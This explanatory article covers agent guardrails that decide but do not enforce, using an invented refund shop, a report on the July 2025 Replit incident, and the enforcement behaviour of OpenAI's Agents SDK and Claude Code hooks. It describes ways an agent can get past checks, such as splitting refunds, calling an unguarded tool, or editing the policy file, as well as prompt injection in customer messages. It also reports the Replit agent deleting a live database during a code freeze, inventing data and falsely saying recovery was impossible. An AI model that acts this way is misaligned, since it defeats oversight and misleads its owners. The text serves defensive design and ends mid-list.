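# AI agent guardrails that decide but do not execute, and how to verify what an agent did

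## What a guardrail decides and what it takes to stop an action

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other systems by sending requests to software that carries them out. It can look up an order, send an email, change a database or pay out money. A guardrail evaluates the model's inputs, its outputs or the actions it proposes, and returns a verdict such as "allow" or "deny".

Many guardrails are decision-only, meaning that they evaluate a proposed action and log the result but cannot stop the action, which a different program carries out. The software around the guardrail has to block any action it denies. Whether anyone can later tell if a denied action ran depends on which records were kept and who kept them. Computer security has dealt with both problems since the early 1970s, and most of the ideas that agents need come from that field.

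### From proposal to report

A language model by itself only produces text. A program called the runtime (many developers say "harness") receives the model's output and acts on it. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. The runtime carries out the call, usually by sending a request to an outside service. The resulting change in that service is called the effect.

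Take an invented case. A shop runs a customer-service agent with a tool that issues refunds through a payment company. Shop policy forbids the agent to refund more than $500 on any one order unless a human supervisor approves. A customer wants $686 back for a coffee machine and complains at length, no supervisor has approved anything, and the model proposes the refund anyway. Five moments now matter:

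1. Proposal: the model writes a tool call for a refund of $686 on this order.
2. Decision: the guardrail compares the call with the policy and returns "deny".
3. Dispatch: the runtime, or some other program, sends the refund request to the payment company.
4. Effect: the payment company's ledger gains an entry of $686 in the customer's favour.
5. Report: the agent tells the customer, or the shop, what it did.

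One moment in the list doesn't necessarily lead to the next, and a later one can happen without an earlier one. A runtime can dispatch a call that no guardrail evaluated. The payment company can post a refund but its reply can get lost, so the runtime records an error for a refund that went through. An agent can also report a refund that never happened. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) similarly distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

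### Deciding and enforcing

Deciding whether to allow an action and enforcing that decision are separate jobs, which a guardrail may or may not combine. Security engineers have standard names for the components that do them. XACML, a language for access rules that the standards body OASIS first published in 2003, has a policy decision point, which works out whether to allow or deny an action, and a policy enforcement point, which lets the action through or stops it. The US standards institute NIST keeps this separation in SP 800-207, its 2020 guidance on "zero trust" networks, but divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which turns it into a command to open or close a connection. The enforcement point sits on that connection.

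In the refund case, the guardrail is the decision point. The enforcement point could be the function in the runtime that dispatches tool calls, a gateway between the runtime and the payment company, or a check inside the payment company's service. There may also be no enforcement point. The guardrail's log entry looks the same in every case.

The word "guardrail" is used inconsistently. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, reserves "runtime guardrail" for mechanisms that intervene during execution by allowing, denying, delaying, escalating or reshaping an action. He places them at the orchestrator or the tool-dispatch boundary, where software can still inspect an action before it has any outside effect. By that definition, a check whose verdict no component enforces is hardly a guardrail. It produces what Koch calls assurance evidence, which can later show which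 controls existed and whether they ran. But his list of possible control decisions also includes "log-only", and many products use the word "guardrail" more loosely.

The enforcement point builds on an older idea, the reference monitor, which goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force. The Air Force needed people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel worried that a malicious user could write programs on it to subvert the mechanism that protected the data. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data or a device against a list of what that program may reach. Anderson required that a working version be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

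Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned the demand for constant invocation into a general design principle called complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a web commentary on the paper, calls this principle "the core of access control today". Another of the paper's principles, fail-safe defaults, requires a system to refuse access unless a rule grants it. A guardrail that only decides satisfies neither principle by itself.

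### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

How much could a well-placed enforcement point achieve, even in principle? Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gave the classic answer for mechanisms that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a mechanism has only the past to go on. It has no information about what the program would do later, or about what it might have done instead. Write P(σ) for "run σ is acceptable". A policy must then meet three requirements before any halting monitor can enforce it:

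- The policy judges each run by itself. A system complies exactly when P(σ) is true of every run σ that it can produce.
- Nothing that happens later repairs a violation. If P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then P is false for τ followed by any continuation.
- Every violation shows after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, then for some number i, P is already false for the first i steps of σ.

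Policies that meet these requirements are safety properties, which rule out some definite bad event. The shop's $500 limit is a safety property, but "every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" is not, because however long a customer has waited, the refund may still come. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can keep a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

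Schneider describes the monitor as an automaton, a small machine whose state summarises the run so far. For the shop, the state would hold the total already refunded on each order. When the agent requests a refund of x dollars, the automaton checks whether the total plus x stays within $500. If it does, the automaton permits the refund and adds x to the total. Otherwise, it halts the run. This catches an agent that splits the $686 into two refunds of $343, whereas a check that looks at each tool call in isolation would let both through. That would be a fault in the check's design rather than in enforcement, though the shop would lose $686 either way.

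A policy can be a safety property and still be unenforceable, because the monitor must also have enough control over its target to stop it. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This rule is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by halting a program, because time keeps passing after the halt. The rule becomes enforceable if the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later built this point into the theory by separating actions that a mechanism can control from actions that it can only observe.

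Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, apply the distinction to AI agents. They study "justified reliance", the condition under which a system may act on a message such as a stored "check passed". Accepted facts and sources must support the claim in the message, the evidence must be current, the system must have authority for the step, and the specification must permit the resulting change in the world. In their framework, a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls and can judge only by what it observes.

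Because a guard can use only what it observes, it has to give the same answer in any two situations that look the same to it. Suppose the shop's guardrail receives the arguments of each tool call but has no access to earlier refunds. A first refund of $343 and a second one on the same order then look identical, and the guardrail must allow both or refuse both. However well it reasons, it needs another source of information to tell them apart.

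Alglave and Cousot also prove that the policy allows every controlled event in a guarded run if three conditions hold. Every event the safeguard accepts must have passed its checks, passing the checks must imply permission under the policy, and the event records must agree with what the components did. The theorem does not cover what users or the outside world do, and the application must supply a correct policy and correct domain knowledge.

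The theorem is about "guarded" runs, which by definition contain no controlled step that the safeguard rejected. It therefore assumes that a rejection stops the step. That assumption is reasonable for a safeguard inside the program that runs the agent's steps, but for a decision-only guardrail it still has to be shown.

### Why the verdict is not enough

A guardrail that only returns verdicts cannot stop an action by itself. Suppose the shop installs the same guardrail in two runtimes. Both check with the guardrail before each tool call, but the first drops every call that comes back with "deny", while the second logs the verdict and dispatches the call anyway. When both runtimes are given the $686 proposal, the guardrail receives the same input, returns the same verdict and writes the same log entry in each. The customer gets nothing under the first runtime but still gets $686 under the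 second.

The guardrail is identical in the two cases, but the outcomes differ. So no property of the guardrail alone, not even perfect accuracy, can guarantee that a denied action does not happen. The guarantee has to come from how the system around the guardrail is set up.

What must that arrangement provide? Four conditions do the job:

- Coverage: every path by which the agent can bring about the effect crosses the enforcement point.
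- Binding: the enforcement point lets nothing through without an "allow", even after an error or a timeout.
- Match: the action that goes through is the action that the guardrail evaluated, and the decision is still valid at that moment.
- Protection: the agent cannot alter or disable the check, which includes the policy, the enforcement point and the channel between the two points.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose the guardrail has denied the $686 refund and the denial still stands, but the agent gets the refund issued anyway. Coverage means the refund request crossed the enforcement point. Protection means the enforcement point was working as its developers built it and received only the guardrail's own verdicts. Binding means the enforcement point had an "allow" when it let the request through. Match means that "allow" was for this refund and was still valid. But this contradicts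 the guardrail's verdict on the refund, which is still "deny", so the agent could not have gotten the refund issued.

The argument covers only what the agent does, not a refund that an employee issues by hand. It also doesn't establish that the guardrail's verdicts are correct. If the guardrail wrongly allows a refund, the four conditions won't stop it.

To stop an action, a guardrail has to cover every way the agent can take it. Suppose the guardrail checks every use of a shop's refund tool and the runtime enforces each verdict, but the agent also has a general tool for web requests and can read a file containing the password for the payment company's interface. After a "deny", the agent can send the refund request itself. Schneider saw the same difficulty in his simplest example, a policy against sending messages after reading a file. The policy is only as good as its definition of "send",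 and a system may offer many ways to send, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", which someone has to find. Developers can at least measure which actions a gateway checks, and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is one example.

Binding tends to fail in more ordinary ways. For example, a developer who doesn't want to keep customers waiting might give the guardrail two seconds to respond and have the runtime carry on if it times out. If the guardrail takes three seconds on a busy afternoon, the refund goes out after two seconds and the "deny" reaches the log one second later. This can happen even when every refund request passes through the enforcement point and nobody has tampered with anything. The principle of fail-safe defaults rules out this design because it requires the runtime to treat a missing answer as a refusal. In a stricter design, the executor itself refuses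 any call that arrives without a valid decision.

Without match, the enforcement point can use an "allow" for one action to let a different action through. For example, the guardrail denies $686, then allows $68.60 when the agent tries again. Between the check and the dispatch, another part of the runtime changes the amount in the shared record of the call, and the payment company receives a request for $686.

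The match can also fail over time, even if the call doesn't change. Suppose a supervisor approves the $686 refund on Monday, then learns on Tuesday that the customer's bank has already reversed the original charge, and withdraws the approval. The guardrail would now return "deny". If the runtime sends the queued refund on Wednesday based on Monday's "allow", the shop pays twice. Alglave and Cousot open their paper with an example of the same problem, in which an agent helps a woman named Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The "ready" message is still in the agent's context and is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify acting on the new one. In the worked version of the example, the safeguard rejects the next step because the evidence for it is stale.

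Protection fails when the agent can modify the system that checks it. If the shop's agent has a tool for editing files, and the refund policy is in a file on the same machine, the agent can respond to a "deny" by changing the limit from 500 to 5000 and proposing the refund again. The guardrail then returns "allow", and the enforcement point correctly lets the refund through. Coverage, binding and match all hold, but the customer receives a $686 refund that the shop's real policy forbids. Anderson's panel feared the same kind of failure in 1972, when it considered that a user could modify the operating system and so suspend its controls. Schneider's remedy is to isolate the monitor so that the monitored program cannot write to the monitor's state or rules.

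Two of Anderson's requirements reappear in the four conditions: constant invocation is coverage, and resistance to tampering is protection. The requirement that the mechanism be small has no counterpart because size affects whether anyone can establish that the other requirements hold, not whether a refund goes through. The panel was scathing about the alternative, which was to hire a "tiger team" to try to break into the system. If the team fails, the panel observed, one has learned only that the security of the system is unknown. Likewise, a shop whose testers spent a week failing to get a forbidden refund past the agent's guardrail still doesn't know whether the guardrail is secure.

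### What a "deny" in the log proves

Suppose an auditor a month later has only the guardrail's log, which contains an entry for the $686 refund with the verdict "deny". If the log is genuine, the entry shows that the guardrail evaluated a call with this description and returned this verdict. The entry doesn't record whether the call was dispatched or what effect it had. In the counterexamples above, the log contains such an entry even though the refund went out.

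An auditor can infer from a missing execution record that an action did not run only if the executing program records everything it runs, and a decision-only guardrail has no control over that. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with one of its own measures, the share of an agent's execution phases that the record covers. The paper notes that the measure does not distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that occurred without leaving a record. Explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might resolve this problem, which the paper lists as open.

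In the same paper, Nian and colleagues allow a check of a policy against a record to have three results: the system complied, it violated the policy, or the record leaves the question undecidable. If a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant recorded steps contains, the result is "undecidable", however many events the log holds. They concede that this is not a deep result, but it is useful to an auditor. For example, "No refund above $500 reaches the ledger without approval" depends on the amount that the payment company posted, and a decision log has no field for that amount. Digitally signing every entry would not change this, because a signature protects the log's contents against later changes but does not add missing data.

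The table lists the possible combinations of decision, effect and report for the refund. A "false success" is a claim that an action was completed when the state of the outside system shows otherwise.

| Decision in the log | Refund in the payment ledger | Agent's report | What happened | Log group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | No | "No refund made" | The denial held and the report is true | A |
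| Deny | No | "Refund made" | The denial held, but the customer expects money: a false success | A |
| Deny | Yes | "Refund made" | A violation, truthfully reported | A |
| Deny | Yes | "No refund made" | A violation that the report conceals | A |
| Allow | Yes | "Refund made" | An ordinary refund | B |
| Allow | Yes | "No refund made" | A refund that someone may now issue a second time | B |
| Allow | No | "Refund made" | A failed refund and a false success | B |
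| Allow | No | "No refund made" | A failed refund, truthfully reported | B |

Someone who has only the decision log can tell group A from group B, but can't tell the cases within a group apart because their log entries are the same. Group A ranges from a denial that worked perfectly to a forbidden payment that went through and was falsely reported.

Keeping the agent's report next to the decision helps somewhat, because it splits each group in two. But a "deny" followed by "no refund made" still fits both the best and worst rows of the table, and the report can distinguish them only if the shop assumes the agent is truthful. The shop can tell which row applies by checking the payment ledger, which is the system of record here, the database whose contents settle whether the effect occurred. An outcome the shop has only from the agent therefore needs a different label from one it has confirmed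 in the ledger.

The table also overstates what the log can show, because it treats the refund as a single attempt. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the content, and gets human approval on the second try. An auditor who finds only the final email cannot tell whether the agent worked properly or kept retrying to get around a policy. For the shop, a "deny" at $686 followed by two "allow" entries at $343 would raise the same question, but only if the auditor has all three entries, in order and tied to the same order number.

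### What such a guardrail is still good for

Decision-only guardrails can still prevent many bad refunds, because most agents are not trying to get around them. When the shop's agent receives "deny" in answer to its tool call, it will usually treat the verdict as advice and apologise to the customer or ask a supervisor. Koch cites results for ToolSafe, which checks each step an agent takes. It reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average and improved the completion of legitimate tasks by roughly 10%. This is a large benefit, but about a third of the harmful calls remained, so the results show that the checks reduce violations without guaranteeing that they prevent them all.

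Anderson's panel described how the designers of commercial computers in 1972 assumed a benign environment and built controls "to contain accidents or errors". A decision-only guardrail takes the same approach. This may be enough for an organization that mainly fears accidental mistakes by its agent, provided that the runtime waits for the verdict and passes it on. It is no longer enough once a customer can plant instructions in a message that the agent reads, because those instructions can target the agent's cooperation with the guardrail.

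The verdicts also help find violations after the fact. Each night the shop can compare the day's "deny" entries with the payment ledger. If a denied refund appears in the ledger, one of the four conditions has failed, and the details often indicate which one. This check requires access to the ledger and finds violations only after the harm is done. Koch's criteria for choosing between prevention and later review are largely whether the harm must be prevented before execution and how hard a mistake is to undo. A shop can sometimes recover a mistaken refund, but if an action can't be reversed, a nightly comparison can only show that the loss occurred and when.

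Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records of them added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which few customers would notice in a chat with an agent. Added running time is therefore a weaker reason to omit these safeguards than it may seem. The engineering work of finding every path to the ledger, which the figure excludes, is likely to be the larger burden.

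Trying out a policy before enforcing it is probably the best use of a guardrail that only decides. Schneider points out that a policy stricter than the intended one still prevents every violation of the intended one, but also forbids acceptable actions. If the shop is considering lowering its limit from $500 to $300, it can have the guardrail log verdicts under the new limit for two weeks while refunds go ahead under the old one, then count how many sound refunds the new limit would have blocked. The agent never meets a refusal under the new limit during the trial, so the log can't show what it would try after one.

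## Replit, July 2025: a deleted database and a false report about recovery

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, told an AI coding agent to stop changing his project. The agent deleted the project's live database and then told him, wrongly, that it could not be restored. Unlike the invented shop, Lemkin had no separate program to reject the agent's actions and could only give it instructions in a chat window.

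The agent belonged to Replit, a company whose website lets people build software by describing what they want. The agent writes the code, runs it and manages the database behind it. Lemkin's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack, a technology news site. He was building a database of business contacts and posted about the work each day on the social network X. Journalists later drew most of their accounts from those posts, which included screenshots of the agent's messages.

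### From prototype to empty database

Lemkin started posting on July 11 and hoped to have a working app in 30 days, according to Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. He enjoyed himself at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes him on July 17 as saying that he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and didn't mind.

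The fabrications began before the deletion. Gil writes that by the fourth day the agent was overwriting parts of the app on its own, producing fake reports and putting invented people into the database. On July 17, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained in a post that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day". He said it had hidden bugs behind made-up data and lied about a unit test, a small program that checks one piece of code. In a later video he described a database of 4,000 fictional people.

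Lemkin also told the agent he was declaring a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* gives the wording as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". When he returned to the project, the records were gone, and on July 18 he posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze. When questioned, the agent said the lost records covered 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies.

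The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his post about this with the date July 18, while The Register gives July 19. Their dates for when he found the deletion also differ by a day. On July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly. Lemkin tried another freeze the same day, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

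### An instruction and an enforced limit

An instruction influences which actions a model proposes, while an enforced limit determines which of those actions can take effect. A rule is an enforced limit if it would prevent the forbidden change even when the model ignored it completely. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction. He typed it into the agent's conversation, and the agent's connection to the database kept working as before.

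That connection reached live records because Replit kept only one database for each app. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* calls this the biggest issue and says the team had never imagined that the preview and live versions shared their data. Replit's later announcement of separate databases, whose opening lines appear in PulseAugur's *Replit AI*, confirms that apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data. The agent already held the database credentials for ordinary development work, so it could reach live data without breaking into anything.

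The freeze fails all four conditions for stopping an action. It had no coverage, because no enforcement point stood between the agent and the database. It was not binding, because only the model applied the rule, and the database accepted commands from anyone with valid credentials. Its wording, "no changes without permission," did make refusal the default, as the principle of fail-safe defaults recommends. There was nothing to match, because no separate check evaluated the destructive command before it ran. If Lemkin had approved one small repair, no mechanism would have tied his approval to that repair. The freeze also had no protection against tampering, though the agent could violate it without changing its text.

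This makes the freeze weaker than a decision-only guardrail. Lemkin relied on the model to judge its own proposals, so he had no separate verdict to compare with the database afterwards.

He also repeated his warnings. SaaStr counts eleven in capital letters and connects them with the freeze, but in the video that The Register quotes, they seem to be about the fictional records instead. Repetition may make a model more likely to comply, but the database could not take any of the warnings into account.

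SaaStr says that Replit's architecture made it impossible for Lemkin to enforce the freeze. Normally, a database owner can enforce one by giving the agent a read-only account, so that a command to delete records returns an error, whatever the model has understood. With a single shared database, though, a read-only account would also have stopped the agent's development work. Replit had to separate the databases before anyone could lock one and keep building with the other.

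The Stack thought "production" was too grand a word for a quickly made pet project and suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual. The criticism has some merit. Lemkin later conceded in SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production* that he had no manual backups or fallback plan, and that the app still had not shipped. But his carelessness doesn't explain why a freeze had no effect on the database, and Masad did not use it as an excuse. He wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible".

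### The claim that recovery was impossible

The agent said that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that Replit did not support database rollbacks. The first claim counts as a false success because the agent reported completing something it had not done, even though the reported result was a disaster.

The restored data refuted both parts. Lemkin could also have checked the first part without attempting a rollback. Two months earlier, Replit's changelog entry *May 16, 2025* (2025) had announced checkpoint previews and "time travel". Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases, explained the mechanism at the time. Neon recorded every change to the data and typically kept up to seven days of history, so an ordinary command to delete records would add a change to that history and leave the earlier states intact. To roll back, Replit requested a branch, a version of the database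 as it stood at a chosen moment, and replaced the current version with it. Neon could create the branch at once because it did not need to copy all the data.

Lemkin repeatedly said that the agent lied, and SaaStr writes that it tried to conceal what it had done. Masad offered a different explanation, quoted by TechTarget, that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That would explain a wrong answer about whether Replit had a rollback feature. It explains less well why the agent claimed to have destroyed every version, since a lack of documentation would give it no reason to say so. Fortune reports that Lemkin himself considered both fabrication and ignorance as explanations. Screenshots of the agent's messages are not enough to determine which is correct.

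Either way, an owner who believed the agent would have had no reason to try the rollback. SaaStr says the false information nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known then what he knows now.

Some reports also repeated the claim of permanent loss after it had been refuted. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes "permanent data loss". It also says the agent fabricated data to cover up the error, although Gil's chronology puts the invented people several days before the deletion. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* says that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, but a few lines later quotes Masad on the one-click restore.

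### Which details have support outside the chat

The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", but Replit does not appear to have published one. Outsiders therefore have no log of the commands the agent ran. Masad's July 20 post, which NDTV reproduces, confirms that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". This is the best evidence for the deletion because it comes from the company that ran the platform and had reason to deny it.

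| Point | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply | Both sides agree |
| Development and live data shared one database | SaaStr and Replit's later announcement | Both sides agree |
| The data was recoverable | Lemkin's report that rollback worked; Masad's statement that backups existed | Both sides agree |
| The loss covered 1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies | The agent's admission, which Lemkin repeats | No published independent count |
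| Lemkin ordered a freeze and gave eleven warnings | Lemkin's account; for the freeze, also the agent's admission | Masad acknowledged complaints about freezes, but the full prompts are not public |
| The agent invented 4,000 people and misreported tests | Lemkin's account | Rests on Lemkin |
| The agent "panicked" when queries returned nothing | The agent's explanation | Rests on the agent |

Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune and Gil credit Lemkin, while an article based on an interview with Masad, excerpted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, says that Replit recovered it. Both are probably loose descriptions of Lemkin using Replit's feature, and who restored the data doesn't affect whether the agent's claim was false.

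The agent's statement that it "panicked" deserves more suspicion than it got in the headlines. The agent used the word when Lemkin pressed it for reasons, after he had asked whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze. His question already contained most of the confession. The agent's explanation can be checked in part, at least in principle, because a query log would show whether its queries had come back empty just before the deletion. But no log could confirm the panic, or the agent's rating of its own conduct as 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe that Lemkin had asked it to apply.

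### What Replit changed

Masad announced the separation of development and production databases in his July 20 post, and said it would prevent such deletions "categorically". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported soon afterwards that the feature was in beta. *Production databases*, part of Replit's current documentation, explains that a setting called DATABASE_URL points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. The agent can usually inspect live data, but only through a read replica, a copy that accepts no changes.

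This is an enforced limit. If the model misreads its instructions and orders the deletion of every record, the command reaches only the development data. But the limit doesn't protect all live data. Some apps use an outside database whose password the user has saved in Replit's Secrets store, which the agent can check. If that password permits writing to live data, Replit's separation of its own databases doesn't protect that data. The agent also writes the code that later runs in the published app with the production connection, so a badly written clean-up routine could delete live records without any direct command from the agent.

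Changes to the structure of the database, such as removing a column, still move from development to production when the user publishes. In *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, Thom describes the choice of a conventional, deterministic program to work out these changes. According to Replit's documentation, the publishing screen flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy of production, and applies them only after approval. This protection depends on the user reading the warning. For instance, a user who doesn't confirm that a column was only renamed loses the data in it.

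Older apps took longer to separate fully. When a user forked an app (made a copy to develop independently), the original system also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until June 8, 2026.

The planning-only mode arrived later in 2025 under the name Plan Mode. Tessl describes it as a read-only mode in which the user can discuss ideas with the agent without any change to the code. If Replit's software withholds the tools for making changes, this prevents unwanted edits while the mode is on, but the announcement includes no explanation of how Replit enforces it. SaaStr welcomed the planned mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. That doubt seems fair for anyone who switches back to Build mode and relies on an instruction again.

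Better rollback makes a deletion recoverable but does not prevent it. Replit's *Data recovery* sets out the limits. The checkpoint rollback now restores only the development database. For production data, Replit keeps a continuous history, by default for seven days, and users can return to any second in it. They can also shorten the history to six hours or switch it off. A restore replaces the current data with the older version, so genuine records added after the chosen moment disappear from the live database, and Replit warns that users cannot then restore to a later point.

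Replit also addressed the false report. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* lists an improvement to the agent's ability to consult documentation before it responds. An agent that has read the right page is more likely to tell a user in Lemkin's position that a rollback exists. Confirming that the rollback restored all the records requires checking the database.

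## OpenAI's Agents SDK and Claude Code: when a verdict arrives and who obeys it

Lemkin had no separate program to evaluate his agent's commands, but developers can now get one ready-made. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, the runner calls the model, the tools, and any guardrails the developer supplies. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs the user's own check programs, called hooks, at fixed points in a session. Both products can stop a tool call, but whether they do depends on when the verdict arrives and what happens if it never does.

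### Checks on messages, answers and tools

The Agents SDK runs checks in three places, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. An input guardrail checks the user's initial message, an output guardrail checks the agent's final answer, and a tool guardrail checks calls to a particular tool. Each guardrail is an ordinary function that might search for a forbidden word or call a second, cheaper model to make the judgement.

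An input or output guardrail flags a problem by setting the field `tripwireTriggered` to true. The runner then throws an exception, an error that interrupts the program, and halts the run. Because the runner enforces the verdict, the developer only has to write code that handles the exception, for instance by telling the customer that the shop can't help with this request.

Halting a run does not undo what the agent has already done. Suppose the shop's agent has issued the $686 refund and written "I have refunded $686" as its final answer. An output guardrail can block that message, but it cannot reverse the refund. The customer gets the money without a message, and the shop loses an accurate report of what the agent did.

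The runner also enforces mistaken verdicts. One of OpenAI's code samples is meant to reject requests for help with maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it triggers the tripwire when the checking model classifies a message as not homework. The version in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* has the correct condition. Another sample, for an output guardrail, treats a missing answer from the checking model as "no violation". Engineers call this failing open, because the action goes ahead when the check produces no result. If the check failed closed, the action would not go ahead.

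### A denial that arrives after the refund

By default, the SDK starts an input guardrail and the main agent at the same time. OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail triggers. Suppose a customer's complaint contains hidden instructions to ignore the refund limit, and the guardrail needs 1.4 seconds to recognise them. With invented times, the run could go like this:

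| Time | Main agent | Input guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The runner sends the message to the model | The runner sends the same message to the guardrail |
| 0.70 s | The model proposes a refund of $686 | Still evaluating |
| 0.75 s | The runner calls the refund tool | Still evaluating |
| 1.05 s | The payment company posts the refund | Still evaluating |
| 1.40 s | The model is writing its reply | Returns "deny" by triggering the tripwire |
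| 1.41 s | The runner throws the exception and halts the run | Finished |

The guardrail correctly denies the request, and the runner halts within a hundredth of a second of the verdict, but the refund is already in the ledger. The shop's log shows a denial followed by a halted run, just as it would if the guardrail had stopped the request in time.

A parallel guardrail can prevent an outside effect only if it finishes before the runner first dispatches a call that has one. Here the guardrail needs 1.4 seconds, but the runner dispatches the call after 0.75 seconds. The SDK doesn't make the runner wait for the guardrail, so a faster main model or a temporary slowdown in the guardrail's model can change the result without any change to the shop's code.

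Setting `runInParallel` to false removes the race because the runner then waits for the guardrail before it calls the main model. In this example, the model never proposes the refund. However, every customer, including those with harmless questions, waits up to 1.4 seconds longer.

A blocking input guardrail still checks only the message, not the refund, so it won't catch an agent that overpays in response to a polite request. It also runs only for the first agent in a workflow, so a refund agent that takes over later doesn't get its own input check. OpenAI advises developers who need a check around every custom tool call to put it next to the tool that creates the side effect.

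### Tool guardrails and human approvals

A guardrail that runs before a tool call can allow the call, skip it and give the model a message, or throw an exception. The shop could use one to read the amount in each refund call and skip any refund above $500 that has no approval.

A guardrail that runs after the tool can return the same rejection, but the rejection only replaces the tool's output. The payment company has already posted the refund when the model receives a message that the call was rejected. The model may then tell the customer that no refund went through, or propose the refund again and cost the shop another $686. The false report would come from the runtime's message, and the model would not have made it up.

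Tool guardrails cover function tools, which developers make by wrapping their own code with the SDK's `tool()` function. They don't cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying patches to files. An agent with a guarded refund tool and an unguarded shell may therefore be able to reach the payment company through the shell.

Human approval is a stricter control. If a tool needs approval, the runner records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns a saved state to the application. The call stays pending until the application approves or rejects it and resumes the run, so the refund doesn't go through if the supervisor never answers. However, the application still has to ask someone to review the call. OpenAI's sample code demonstrates the mechanism by approving every pending call in a loop, so a developer who copied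 it would get a pause with no review.

The application can also store the state and resume it much later. The supervisor's approval stays tied to the pending call, but the facts behind the approval can change in the meantime, as they did when the customer's bank reversed the charge on Tuesday. The refund tool should check those facts again when it runs.

For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and blocking that action if the review times out or is unavailable. Developers have to build this themselves, because applications made with the SDK do not inherit the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The separate OpenAI Guardrails library has a setting that raises an exception when a guardrail fails to execute properly.

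### Claude Code's hooks before and after a tool call

In Claude Code, a PreToolUse hook runs after the model writes a tool call but before the call executes. A PostToolUse hook runs after the call succeeds. Either hook is often a short script that receives a description of the call and responds with printed text or an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends.

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example in which the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Claude Code passes the command to a hook script, which finds `rm -rf` and prints a "deny" with a reason. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. The script could also have blocked the call by ending with exit code 2, which works even if the script also prints "allow".

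A hook that exits with code 0 and prints no decision neither blocks nor approves the call, which continues to Claude Code's ordinary permission rules. When several hooks return different decisions, a "deny" from any of them prevails.

After the tool has run, exit code 2 only shows the hook's error text to the model. A PostToolUse hook can also return a decision named "block", but this can't stop the call because it has already run. Such hooks are useful for feedback, such as running a project's tests after each edit and giving the model the failures to fix.

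Users can also set `async` to true, which makes a hook run in the background while Claude Code carries on. The hook's decisions then have no effect, even if a PreToolUse hook returns "deny". This setting makes the hook a decision-only guardrail without changing its script or verdicts.

### When the hook itself fails

If a hook that runs before a tool call fails, Claude Code usually proceeds with the call. It treats exit codes other than 0 and 2 as non-blocking errors, including 1, the conventional Unix code for failure. The call therefore continues if a policy script crashes with code 1 or can't start because someone mistyped its path.

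Timeouts have the same result. Claude Code gives a command hook ten minutes by default, then cancels it and discards its output. Anthropic tells users "don't count on a stalled hook to act as a gate". The ordinary permission rules still apply, so the user may get a prompt or a separate rule may deny the call, but a user who relied on the hook alone has lost the only check.

Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to "block" on a command hook or an HTTP hook, which sends the call to a web address for evaluation. Claude Code then refuses the call if the hook crashes, times out, can't start or returns unreadable output. The setting has no effect on background hooks.

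Some failures block the call even without this setting:

- A callback hook in Anthropic's own Agent SDK blocks the call when it times out.
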